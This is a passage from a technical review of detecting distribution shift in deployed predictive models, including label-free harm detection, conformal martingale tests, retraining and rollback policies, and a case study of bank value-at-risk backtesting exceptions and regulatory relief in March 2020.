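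Requiring evidence of harm as well as drift can also reduce needless alarms. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, average drift across all inputs, using KS gaps for numeric inputs and a similar measure for categorical ones, and combine this average with checks on the model's ranking and calibration. They write that this triggers updates only when drift coincides with a measurable loss of reliability. Their decision rule does this for moderate drift, but for severe drift it retrains the model even if both checks pass. The checks also need each year's outcomes, so the approach loses the speed advantage of detectors that use only inputs.

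### Telling corrupted data from drift

An input detector can raise the same alarm for a recession and for a broken data feed. To tell them apart, Sadeghian and colleagues run feature-quality checks before the data reach the drift detector. Their program treats a feed as suspect if:

- too many values are missing
- a column stays at one value for much longer than it ever did in clean data
- a column's mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline
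- the typical difference between one value and the next changes

The last check looks for a fault that replaces real readings with random draws from past ones. The mean and variance then stay almost the same, but a temperature that used to move by a tenth of a degree between readings now jumps about. The limit for constant columns must be set separately for each column, because on real data a single limit flagged columns that were legitimately idle, such as one with seasonal runs of zeros. The program updates its baseline only with data that pass the checks, so that a fault can't gradually become part of the baseline. It also withholds suspect cases from the drift detector. None of this needs labels, so the checks run without delay.

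A change in means or variances is weaker evidence of a fault than missing values or frozen columns, because a real shock can also cause it. Road traffic readings fell sharply in the 2020 lockdowns, for example, even though the sensors were working. All of these checks would probably have missed the Equifax fault of 2022, because the wrong values still differed from person to person and looked plausible. Recalculating a small sample of scores from the original records would have been a better test.

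Katz proposes a different check, which needs recent labels. The operator fits a small "shadow" model to recent data and compares it with the model in service. If both do badly, the likely cause is the data pipeline; if the shadow does much better, the world has probably changed. This works for faults that destroy information but can fail when a fault is consistent. For example, if a supplier starts sending incomes in cents instead of dollars, a shadow trained on the new numbers will predict well, and the operator will wrongly conclude that borrowers have changed.

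Faults and real changes can also occur together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* warns that a test assuming only one is present can misestimate how much performance the model has lost.

### Estimating harm without labels

Researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan developed a way to look for harm directly. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, proceed in four steps:

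1. Train a second model to predict, from the inputs alone, how large the first model's error will be.
2. On old labelled data, find a cut-off for the predicted error that picks out many of the truly large errors, while at most about a fifth of the cases it flags are false.
3. In service, track the share of cases above the cut-off, and subtract the share of false flags seen in the old data and a margin for chance.
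4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the old rate of correctly flagged large errors by more than a tolerance.

The margin in step 3 is wide enough to hold across all checks together, so checking after every case does not push false alarms above the chosen rate. This guarantee holds only if false flags are no more common in service than they were in the old data.

The method can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. In tests on four sets of tabular data, the second model explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in the errors, yet the method detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. An older test applied to the predicted errors detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. However, the shifts in these tests suited the method. The researchers had removed most examples of some group from the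 first model's training data and then brought the group back. The second model could still learn from labelled examples of that group, which nobody would have had for the applicants of April 2020.

In a harder test, Amoukou and colleagues used US census data to train models to predict income in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. An alarm therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is fine.

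Other signals may serve the same purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among predictive models, and reports few false alarms for harmless shifts on standard benchmarks and on a large set of hospital records. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies a type of pretrained model for tables, changed an existing detector so that it raises an alarm only if the model's confidence has also dropped. The detector then raised no alarm on 83 percent of harmless shifts, up from 50 percent, while its detection of harmful ones fell from 80 to 77 percent. On one hospital-readmission dataset, the original detector raised an alarm for the harmless shift every time, and the new one never did.

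All these methods use only the inputs and what models compute from them, so they fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. Solozobov checked this by reversing the recorded outcome of 3 percent of loans in the first year, rising to 25 percent from the fifth, without changing the inputs. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same, which Solozobov acknowledges was inevitable because none of them uses the outcomes. This is still a serious limit. In 2020, the rise in unemployment would have set off an alarm at a bank, but nothing in the inputs showed that its model was now overestimating the risk.

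### Using a few labels

A small number of labels reduces this problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the labels for most cases and use true labels for a few to correct the guesses:

estimated error = average error by guessed labels + (average error by true labels − average error by guessed labels, both on the truly labelled cases)

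The correction in brackets keeps the estimate right on average, however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner. In an experiment with images that became gradually noisier, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. In a similar experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 530. The guessed labels gave only a modest gain. The default settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm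 over the whole run.

The method helps when labels are expensive but available right away, such as when a company can pay someone to grade a language model's answers. It doesn't help when the label depends on a future event, such as whether a borrower will default next year.

Some tasks offer a substitute for labels. Phone networks, for example, send known signals, called pilots, so that receivers can work out how the radio channel distorts everything else. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) hide some pilots from the model, ask it to reconstruct them and feed the resulting error estimate into a cumulative-sum test, a close relative of Page–Hinkley. In simulations, the detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 settings, and in 128 after they adjusted the alarm level for rare large values. But a detector can measure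 its chosen error accurately even when that error is a poor guide to what users experience. When the researchers used the same estimate to switch between the model and a conventional method, the receiver failed to decode 33 to 39 percent of data blocks, compared with 16 to 17 percent for the conventional method alone.

Amoukou and Zhang both define harm by comparing the average error *since monitoring began* with the old level plus a tolerance, so a long quiet period delays detection. If the error rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent, as before, but after 10,000 quiet cases and with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the average passes 7 percent only after 2,500 more cases, even if every label is known immediately. Page–Hinkley needs about 250. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens the wait, but every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

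### Betting against stability

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its detector on an imaginary gambler who bets that conditions have changed. For each new case, the method computes the prediction error, ranks it against the errors in earlier cases, and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1. A small p means an unusually large error. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely and no betting strategy wins on average.

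The gambler starts with one unit of money. A bet on large errors multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a case with p = 0.1 turns 1 into 1.4, and a case with p = 0.9 turns it into 0.6. The alarm sounds when the money reaches a level c. Under stable conditions, the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the operator accepts a false-alarm chance of at most 1 percent over the detector's whole life, and fourteen cases in a row at p = 0.1 would trigger the alarm. Statisticians call the gambler's running total a conformal test martingale.

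When the mix of inputs shifts mildly, *WATCH* gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so that a harmless covariate shift does not raise an alarm. A companion test that uses only the inputs determines when this reweighting begins. If the main test raises an alarm and the companion does not, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. However, a lockdown changes both the inputs and their relation to outcomes, so it would also set off both tests, and this rule would miss the concept drift.

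The main test needs the outcome of every case, and only the companion test works without outcomes. In the experiments, outcomes arrived immediately. The table compares *WATCH* with an older test that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the predicted range. It gives the average number of cases between a concept shift and the alarm, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Data | *WATCH* | Older test |
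|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Much of this lead disappears if the operator accepts occasional false alarms and restarts the test after each one. The delays are then 102 versus 111 cases for medical spending, 156 versus 154 for bicycle hire, and 143 versus 193 for superconductors.

### Whether the change will last

No detector can show whether a change will last, because detectors use only data up to the present, and a two-month disruption can produce the same first 250 errors as a permanent change. A detector running on the Munich surgery model in April 2020 could have measured the model's loss of accuracy, but it could not have predicted that most of the loss would reverse without an update.

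Bayesian changepoint detection includes a hazard rate, the rate at which conditions change. If that rate is constant, the method can't forecast a shift from the data, because the expected time until the next change is always λ steps, a number the operator chose beforehand. Katz accepts this limit and lets evidence build up before updating, which works when waiting does little harm. If the shift reverses quickly, the signal fades before it justifies an update.

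The cause of a change is usually a better guide to how long it will last than statistics computed from the incoming data. In 2020, for example, a bank could learn from the law when the extra unemployment benefits were due to end, but it couldn't learn that date from its loan applications.

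## Telling a changed world from a broken model: bank risk models in March 2020

A drift alarm can go off because a model was badly built or because conditions changed faster than any model could have followed, and the alarm alone doesn't show which. US banks faced this question in March 2020, under a rule that increased the capital a bank had to hold if its model set off enough alarms. The rule also specifies who may waive that increase, and the regulators' staff later published their diagnosis of the alarms.

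### Value at risk and the multiplier

Banks that trade securities use models to estimate *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The simplest method, historical simulation, applies each day's market movements from the past year to the current portfolio and ranks the results. With 250 trading days in a year, VaR is roughly the third-worst loss, so the estimate rises sharply only after two or three days of extreme losses.

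VaR helps determine the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses:

capital for market risk = multiplier × (VaR + stressed VaR) + other charges

Stressed VaR is the same estimate made with data from the most turbulent period available, which before 2020 almost always meant 2008. The formula uses losses over ten days, but banks test their models on single days. A *backtesting exception* is a day on which the loss exceeds that day's VaR. This hypothetical loss is what the bank would have lost, excluding fees, if it had held the previous evening's portfolio unchanged.

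An accurate model should have two or three exceptions in 250 business days. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions and then rises. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets out the scheme and gives the probabilities below.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if VaR covers 99% of days, as it should | Chance if it covers only 97% |
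|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 63% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 48% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22% |

The increases in the multiplier are roughly what it would take to restore 99 percent coverage. With five exceptions in 250 days, VaR appears to cover 98 percent of days. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, VaR would have to be about 14 percent higher to cover 99 percent, and raising the base multiplier of 3 by that much gives about 3.4. The multiplier therefore works like an automatic overlay on the capital figure.

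With five to nine exceptions, the bank can avoid the increase by proving its model is sound. The Basel Committee asks banks to document and explain every exception, and lists the possible explanations. The bank's systems may have recorded its positions wrongly, or the model may be too crude. Markets may have moved more than the model predicted, or in unusual combinations. The bank may have been unlucky, or have lost money on trades made during the day. Only recording errors and a crude model are clearly faults that the bank should repair.

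The increase is supposed to be automatic at ten exceptions, because an accurate model almost never has that many. But the probabilities in the table assume that days are independent, and in a crash the bad days cluster. The Basel Committee anticipated that a "major regime shift" could produce many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason, unless a bank updated its estimates instantly. It allowed supervisors to respond differently in that case, but only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

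### How good could a model have been?

Nine of the largest US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). The quarter had 62 trading days, so accurate models in normal markets would have had fewer than one exception each. Hypothetical losses on the days with exceptions came to $6.3 billion. Corporate credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions and interest rate trading to 32.

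Abboud and colleagues, who work for the Federal Reserve, first checked how unusual the markets were. On March 12, the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, rose 24.9 points, about 3.6 times as much as on a one-in-a-hundred day in 2007–2009. The US stock market fell 12 percent on its worst day, compared with 6 percent on a one-in-a-hundred day in the earlier crisis. These comparisons exaggerate the difference between the two periods, because they set the single worst day of early 2020 against a day that was very bad but not the worst of 2007–2009. They still show that the shock was large, but a large shock can also expose a bad model.

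They therefore also asked how many exceptions other models would have had. Their main benchmark was GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which volatility rises after large market moves and then fades:

tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's surprise)² + β × today's variance

A GARCH model's parameters and its input data can both be out of date. The parameters ω, α and β are fitted to past returns, so refitting them changes how strongly the model reacts to a surprise. The daily returns can also arrive late if a bank is slow to load market data. With fresh data, the model responds to yesterday's fall even if its parameters are old.

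Abboud and colleagues ran several versions on stock, Treasury and corporate-bond indices and on a portfolio split equally among the three. The table gives the number of exceptions in the first quarter of 2020.

| Benchmark model | Mixed portfolio | Stocks | Treasuries | Corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, refitted daily | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| GARCH, refitted every two weeks | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
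| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 and data a week late | 11 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Historical simulation | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Historical simulation, data a week late | 9 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

On the mixed portfolio, updating the parameters prevented three of nine exceptions. Refitting every day was no better than refitting every two weeks, so a bank could have refitted every two weeks without losing any benefit and had time for checks between updates. On stocks and corporate bonds alone, late data did more damage than old parameters. These differences are a few days in a single quarter, so the ranking could be different in another crisis.

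It is clearer that refitting helps with the second bad day but not with the first. Even the best version had six exceptions, which on their own would have raised the multiplier to 3.5. Suppose the market is calm and the model expects a daily volatility of 1 percent. If returns follow a normal distribution, VaR is about 2.3 percent, and a sudden fall of 5 percent is an exception whatever the parameters are. The next day, a GARCH model with the α and β estimated on March 6 would put VaR at about 6.5 percent, and one with the values estimated on March 28 would put it at about 7.5 percent. The new values were also uncertain. The estimate of α rose from 0.29 to 0.39, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11.

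Abboud and colleagues conclude that market conditions, rather than serious faults in the banks' models, caused most of the exceptions, because the banks' average was close to the best benchmark's. Katz's "shadow" model test would have wrongly identified the data pipeline as the cause here, because old and freshly fitted models both did badly. The data were sound, but the shock arrived faster than any model could adapt to it.

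The match between 6.3 and 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. Abboud and colleagues point out that banks tend to set VaR too high, since underestimating it costs them more than overestimating it. A slow model with a generous margin can have as few exceptions as a fast one without a margin. They also cite Anderson and Mawhirter, who found that the VaR models of individual trading desks were slow to incorporate new information during the crash. The portfolios also differ, since the banks held complicated positions and the benchmark held three indices. Finally, 6.3 is an average, so one bank could have had two exceptions and another twelve.

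### Who overruled the penalty

The US capital rule requires a bank to apply the higher multiplier unless its main federal regulator tells it in writing that something else is appropriate. *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (regreport.info, 2020) reproduces a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bulletin says that when regulators use this power, they generally consider whether a regime shift has occurred. Its examples are abrupt and unusual moves in interest or exchange rates, political upheavals and natural disasters.

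In March and April 2020, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told the affected banks that they could keep using their December 31, 2019 multipliers until September 30, 2020. The regulators said that finding the cause of the exceptions might take more time, and that the penalty could meanwhile require capital out of proportion to the banks' risks. Keeping the old multipliers reduced required capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9 percent of what the market-risk rules would otherwise have required.

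While the cap was in force, regulators asked banks for data on each exception, including the losses and the market movements behind it. They then replaced the cap with a narrower measure that excluded only the exceptions from March 6 to March 27, a period of 16 trading days. Exceptions outside those dates still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks specific to one bank.

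Other operators could structure their decisions the same way. A named authority suspended the penalty for a stated reason until a fixed date, and used the time to find out how much of the suspension was justified. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert could similarly record who decided, why, when the alert will come back on, and which cases staff caught late while it was off. However, the OCC published its explanation only after the banks had received their notices, and regreport.info noted that the Federal Reserve had not yet published a similar one.

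### Britain and the euro area

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) acknowledged that EU law did not give European supervisors the full discretion that the Basel rules allow. This probably explains why the first British and euro-area measures left the backtesting penalty in place and reduced a different charge.

| | United States | Britain | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
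| First measure | Multiplier stays at its December 2019 level | Bank subtracts the increase from another capital charge | Supervisor lowers a separate multiplier |
| Time limit at the start | September 30, 2020 | Review after six months | Review after six months |
| Later rule | Exceptions from March 6 to 27 do not count | Banks apply to exclude exceptions | Supervisors may exclude exceptions case by case |

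In Britain, banks hold extra capital for risks that their VaR model leaves out. The PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, let them reduce this extra capital by the amount that new exceptions added to their VaR-based requirement. In its worked example, a bank goes from four exceptions to seven, and its VaR-based requirement rises from 1,000 to 1,217. The extra capital falls from 400 to 183, so the total stays at 1,400. The extra capital could not fall below zero, so a bank that held little of it could offset only part of the increase.

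The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lowered its "qualitative" multiplier. Supervisors set this multiplier to compensate for the possibility that a bank underestimates its capital needs (ECB, 2020). *Rewards for failure*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, pointed out that, perversely, banks with better models were the least able to offset the penalty. This was probably because supervisors had given them a lower multiplier to begin with, which left less to cut. The British design has a similar flaw, since a bank whose VaR model left out few risks also had less to subtract.

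The EU regulation of June 2020 replaced these workarounds by letting supervisors directly exclude exceptions that occurred between January 1, 2020 and December 31, 2021, provided that they did not result from deficiencies in the model. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended the British offset on September 30 and told banks to apply under the new law. The European window was much longer than the American one and included 18 months still to come, but a bank had to justify its request to get any relief.

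### Was the relief justified?

The argument for the relief is that a higher multiplier would have raised capital requirements at a bad time. Requirements were already going up because VaR rises with volatility, and banks were losing money on existing positions while their customers needed to trade and borrow. Regulators feared that a further increase would make banks cut back on trading and lending, which would have deepened the downturn. The relief removed only the increase from the multiplier.

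How much harm it prevented is unknown. The $3.3 billion was spread over as many as 32 bank holding companies, and Abboud and colleagues do not estimate how much trading or lending the extra requirement would have stopped. They report that the largest banks made an overall trading profit in March because gains on new positions more than covered the losses on old ones. Trading losses were therefore not reducing these banks' capital, but a higher charge on every position could still have discouraged them from adding positions.

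The main objection, which applies to the American measure as well as the European ones, is that relief can reward weak models. Suppose all the benchmark exceptions in the mixed portfolio fell between March 6 and March 27. Relief would have erased 11 exceptions for the model with old parameters and late data, and six for the model refitted daily. Both would return to a multiplier of 3, but the first would have avoided an increase of a third and the second an increase of a sixth. Slow updating also does the most damage in the excluded weeks, so excluding them removes the best evidence of which banks keep their models current.

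Regulators could instead have disregarded only as many exceptions as a good benchmark had on a similar portfolio. Five exceptions would then still have counted against the neglected model, and its multiplier would have been 3.4. This approach would have required a separate benchmark for each bank. Nobody could have built those in March, but it might have been feasible by September.

The findings also call for caution because Federal Reserve staff were judging a decision by the Federal Reserve. Most of their data on the causes of the exceptions are confidential, so outsiders can't check that part. However, anyone can repeat the benchmark test with public indices, and the staff published several facts that weaken their own case, including the banks' profits and habit of overstating VaR.

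### Declaring a regime shift since 2020

The EU has since written criteria for the next such decision. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of April 23, 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, decides whether extraordinary circumstances exist. It must find that:

- there has been significant financial stress across borders or a major regime shift
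- this probably makes the test results a poor guide to whether banks' models are adequate

If the European Banking Authority (EBA) declares extraordinary circumstances, supervisors may relax the rules for banks. The EBA has to consider whether volatility reached levels comparable to those of 2008 or the pandemic, or changed by a comparable amount. It also looks at how quickly the change came and whether correlations between markets suddenly moved. Higher volatility alone may not be enough. The criteria took effect on August 21, 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS on extraordinary circumstances under CRR published in OJ* (2025).

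This is more precise than the American list of examples, but it contains no numerical thresholds because the Commission considers every crisis unique. The second condition also requires the EBA to find that the tests have become misleading, so the EBA must already have some way to tell a changed market from a bad model, such as the benchmark comparison.

In future, fewer US banks may have to tell a changed market from a broken model. In March 2026, regulators proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days (Aschettino and Pippett, 2026, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a standard formula would become the default, and a bank could use its own models only with approval and only for trading desks where they are robust enough.

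Under international rules, models are already assessed desk by desk. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year normally has to switch to the standard formula. In a regime shift, supervisors may let the desk keep its model but can require it to incorporate the shift quickly while still following its normal update procedures. The 1996 framework suggested nearly the same thing. Neither the OCC's explanation nor the Federal Reserve staff's account mentions such a requirement in 2020, so a bank with outdated parameters could have received the relief without having to update them.

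## Choosing between waiting, retraining and rolling back

An operator whose model has started to fail can leave it in service, retrain it or return to an earlier version. Waiting prolongs the errors if conditions have changed. Retraining takes time and can put a worse model into service, and the earlier version may be as outdated as the current one. The operator usually has to choose before knowing whether the change is real or how long it will last.

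### The cost of retraining and the cost of waiting

Katz reduces the choice between waiting and retraining to two costs. The *churn cost* covers the staff time and computing that a retraining takes, and the risk that the new version is worse. The *bias cost* is the loss from the old model's errors if conditions have changed and the operator waits. If P(shift) is the probability that conditions have changed, then:

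average cost of retraining = churn cost

average cost of waiting = P(shift) × bias cost

Retraining is therefore cheaper on average when:

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

With a churn penalty of 2 and a bias penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the average penalty is 3 for waiting and 2 for retraining.

This version assumes the operator bears the churn cost whether or not conditions have changed. A follow-up paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), counts that cost only if nothing has changed. The average cost of retraining then falls to (1 − P(shift)) × churn cost, and the threshold becomes churn / (churn + bias), or 2/12 = 0.167. The two versions nearly agree when the bias cost is much larger than the churn cost. When the costs are equal, the first never recommends retraining, while the second recommends it at any probability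 of a shift above 0.5.

The threshold depends on how long the model would otherwise stay outdated. Katz puts the cost of retraining at about $1,000, which includes four hours of an engineer's work and an allowance for the risk of a faulty release. Outdated forecasts cost $500 a day. If the model would stay outdated for ten days, the bias cost is $5,000 and the threshold is again 0.2. For three days the threshold is 0.67, and for two days or less retraining never pays. The operator therefore has to estimate how long the change will last, which no detector can do.

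Katz recommends halving and doubling the assumed costs to see whether the decision changes. In the ten-day example, this moves the threshold anywhere between 0.05 and 0.8, so rough cost estimates can settle only the clear cases.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that retraining removes the whole bias cost, but the old model keeps making errors while developers train and test its replacement, and they have few labelled cases to train it on in the first weeks of a regime shift. If retraining removes only half the bias cost in the example, the threshold doubles to 0.4. If it removes less than a fifth, retraining isn't worth it even when the shift is certain. Retraining can also make a model worse. In Munich, the surgery model retrained on first-wave records did worse that summer than the one left alone.

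The rule also leaves out what an operator can learn by waiting. Suppose P(shift) is 0.3, retraining costs 2, and one more week of data would settle whether conditions have changed. If they have, the extra errors during that week are a loss of 1. Waiting a week and then retraining only if necessary gives an average loss of 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9, compared with 2 for retraining now. Under the rule, the operator would still retrain at once, because the rule compares retraining now only with leaving the model alone for the whole period. Katz acknowledges that including the value of waiting can move the threshold. *The Challenger* (2025) treats replacing a model as a repeated choice between switching to the candidate, discarding it and continuing as before. When labels take a year to arrive, though, the operator learns very little by waiting an extra week.

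### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Many operators avoid the decision by retraining on fixed dates. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this with retraining after an alarm. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in service while the new one trained. For models that are not updated between retrainings, the fixed schedule did better after both abrupt and gradual changes. On artificial data, its accuracy was about 9 to 16 percentage points higher. An alarm based on the recent error rate used most of its retrainings on noise before the change came. Another alarm, ADWIN, missed gradual changes and left many of its retrainings unused. Alarms did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth.

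Slow training also causes scheduled retrainings to be skipped. If 20 retrainings are planned over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If each takes 520 cases to train and release, every second one is skipped because the previous one is still in progress, so only about half take place.

In Katz's simulation with a simple regression model, by contrast, an alarm that compared the model in service with a continuously updated copy beat the best fixed schedule in all 72 settings in which conditions changed, with a total cost 32 percent lower on average. The results differ largely because the studies score retraining differently. In Dasari's experiments an unused retraining earns no credit, which favours a schedule that uses them all, whereas in Katz's simulation every retraining adds to the total cost. The change also always starts halfway through Dasari's artificial data. An operator whose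 validators need weeks to check each new version is closer to Katz's case.

Katz also tested the cost rule itself, using an estimate of the loss from waiting. It beat a well-tuned cumulative-sum alarm in only 6 of the 72 settings. The rule depends on estimates, and errors in them can outweigh the benefit of its better logic. Katz could also tune both policies on simulated histories of similar shifts, which nobody had in March 2020.

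When the model instead learned a little from every new case, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of Dasari's 54 comparisons. This result comes from a linear model with immediate labels. Continuous learning would also leave a bank without a fixed version to validate.

### Recalibrating first

Recalibrating a model takes fewer resources than retraining it. Rahman and Tabassum's drift-triggered policy recalibrates after moderate drift and retrains only after severe drift. They tested it on 1.35 million loans, assigning a cost of 5 to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration. The table covers 2010 to 2018. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

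| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. At the stated prices, those updates cost 7, so the figure of 12 probably includes the initial training. The policy improved ranking about three fifths as much as yearly retraining did, but its predicted default rates were almost as far off as those of the never-updated model.

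Rahman and Tabassum put more weight on how much ranking and calibration changed from year to year. The drift-triggered policy was the steadiest by this measure, and yearly recalibration was less steady than no updates, probably because each correction reflects the quirks of a single year. The evidence is thin because it covers only nine years, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers chose the thresholds on those same years. They also treat the outcomes of one year's loans as known when the next year begins, which is too early for many loans.

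### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

All these policies assume that an update, once made, stays in place. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues call Retrain-Alert-Rollback can also ask for help or reverse an update. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70 percent of a training window of 2,700 cases has labels. The window starts at the estimated beginning of the change, so the new model learns only from the new conditions.
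- The incumbent's accuracy has fallen at least 5 percentage points below its earlier level.

If the detector has raised an alarm but another condition is not met, the system alerts staff, keeps the current model in service and monitors it more closely. It can still retrain once enough labels arrive. The accuracy condition measures how much accuracy the current model has lost, which may be more than a new model can recover, so the system tests the new model's benefit during its release.

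That release is a canary release, in which a new version handles a small share of live cases before it gets the rest. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes live cases but its outputs go only into a log. In Retrain-Alert-Rollback, the canary release has two stages:

1. The challenger handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have labels.
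2. It then handles every case until 600 have labels, while the incumbent scores the same cases in the background.

The system returns to the incumbent if the challenger is more than 3 percentage points less accurate, if it does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or if the inputs look corrupted. To be promoted, the challenger must also win enough of the cases on which exactly one of the two models is right:

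(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) ≥ 1

With 60 such cases, the challenger must win at least 34. A challenger that is only equally good would pass about one time in six, so this is a modest standard of evidence.

After a sharp change, it could be a mistake to stop a challenger before labels arrive just because it often disagrees with the incumbent. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct challenger disagrees with the outdated incumbent on almost every case. Before labels arrive, the system therefore intervenes only if the challenger both disagrees often and gives the same answer every time while the incumbent's answers still vary.

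After a rollback, the system pauses retraining for a period that depends on the cause.

| Cause of the rollback | Pause in retraining | Early end |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs | Up to 5,000 cases | After 200 clean cases in a row |
| Challenger not accurate enough | 1,500 cases | Emergency override |

The emergency override applies only if a minimum time has passed, the inputs are clean, enough labels are available, and accuracy has fallen far more than the usual 5 points. The higher bar keeps the system from immediately repeating the retraining that just failed. The override only ends the pause, so the next challenger still has to pass the canary release.

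### When a fix arrives too late

All these checks take time. Sadeghian and colleagues measure a full cycle in cases, from the start of the change to the promotion of a new model:

cycle = longer of (detection delay, label delay + labelled cases needed for training) + (label delay + 300 / 0.2) + (label delay + 600)

With a label delay of 800 cases, the wait for training data is 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases. The canary stages add 2,300 and 1,400, for a total of 6,390 cases, or 64 days at 100 cases a day. The canary stages account for more than half of that. The formula includes the label delay three times, so a bank that waited a year for each label would spend three years on label delays alone.

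A fix arrives too late if conditions change again before the cycle ends. In one test stream, made from weather data, conditions reversed every 2,253 cases, so they would have reversed two or three times before a new model could finish its canary release. In a stream of insect-sensor readings, at least 25,497 cases passed between abrupt changes, enough for four cycles.

Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that their system would do better where the cycle fits between changes, which can be checked on seven streams. If one retraining counts as much as one wrong prediction, the system beat simply retraining after every alarm on two of the three streams where the cycle fits. It lost on three of the four streams where the cycle doesn't fit and roughly tied on the other. This matches their prediction, but seven streams are few, and one of the two wins became a loss with a different type of model.

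An operator can shorten the cycle by replacing the first canary stage with a shadow deployment, in which the challenger scores every case in the background. The challenger then needs only 300 cases, instead of 1,500, to collect its 300 labelled ones. This works for a weather forecast, whose outcome doesn't depend on the prediction. It works less well for a loan, because the bank never learns whether an applicant the incumbent rejected would have repaid.

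### Results on 13 streams

Eight of the 13 test streams were real, and five were real streams with artificial changes added. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system with six other policies: never updating, retraining on a schedule, retraining after every alarm, sending alerts only, retraining after every alarm with a canary release, and retraining only when the estimated gain exceeds the cost. They scored most of the policies as follows, with R as the cost of a retraining measured in wrong predictions:

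utility = correct predictions − R × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

They had expected their system to beat the others in most cases, but it did not. At R = 1, either scheduled retraining or retraining after every alarm had the highest or joint-highest score on every stream. R = 1 is unrealistic for many operators, however, because it means that a single wrong prediction costs as much as a retraining, which is $1,000 in Katz's example. If a wrong prediction costs $5, R is 200.

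At higher costs, results depended on the stream. On four streams, there was a range of R in which the system beat never updating, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining. These ranges began between 41 and 237 and ended between 961 and 1,984, above which never updating was better. Four other streams had no such range. On the remaining five, whether there was one depended on which cases were randomly sent to the challenger.

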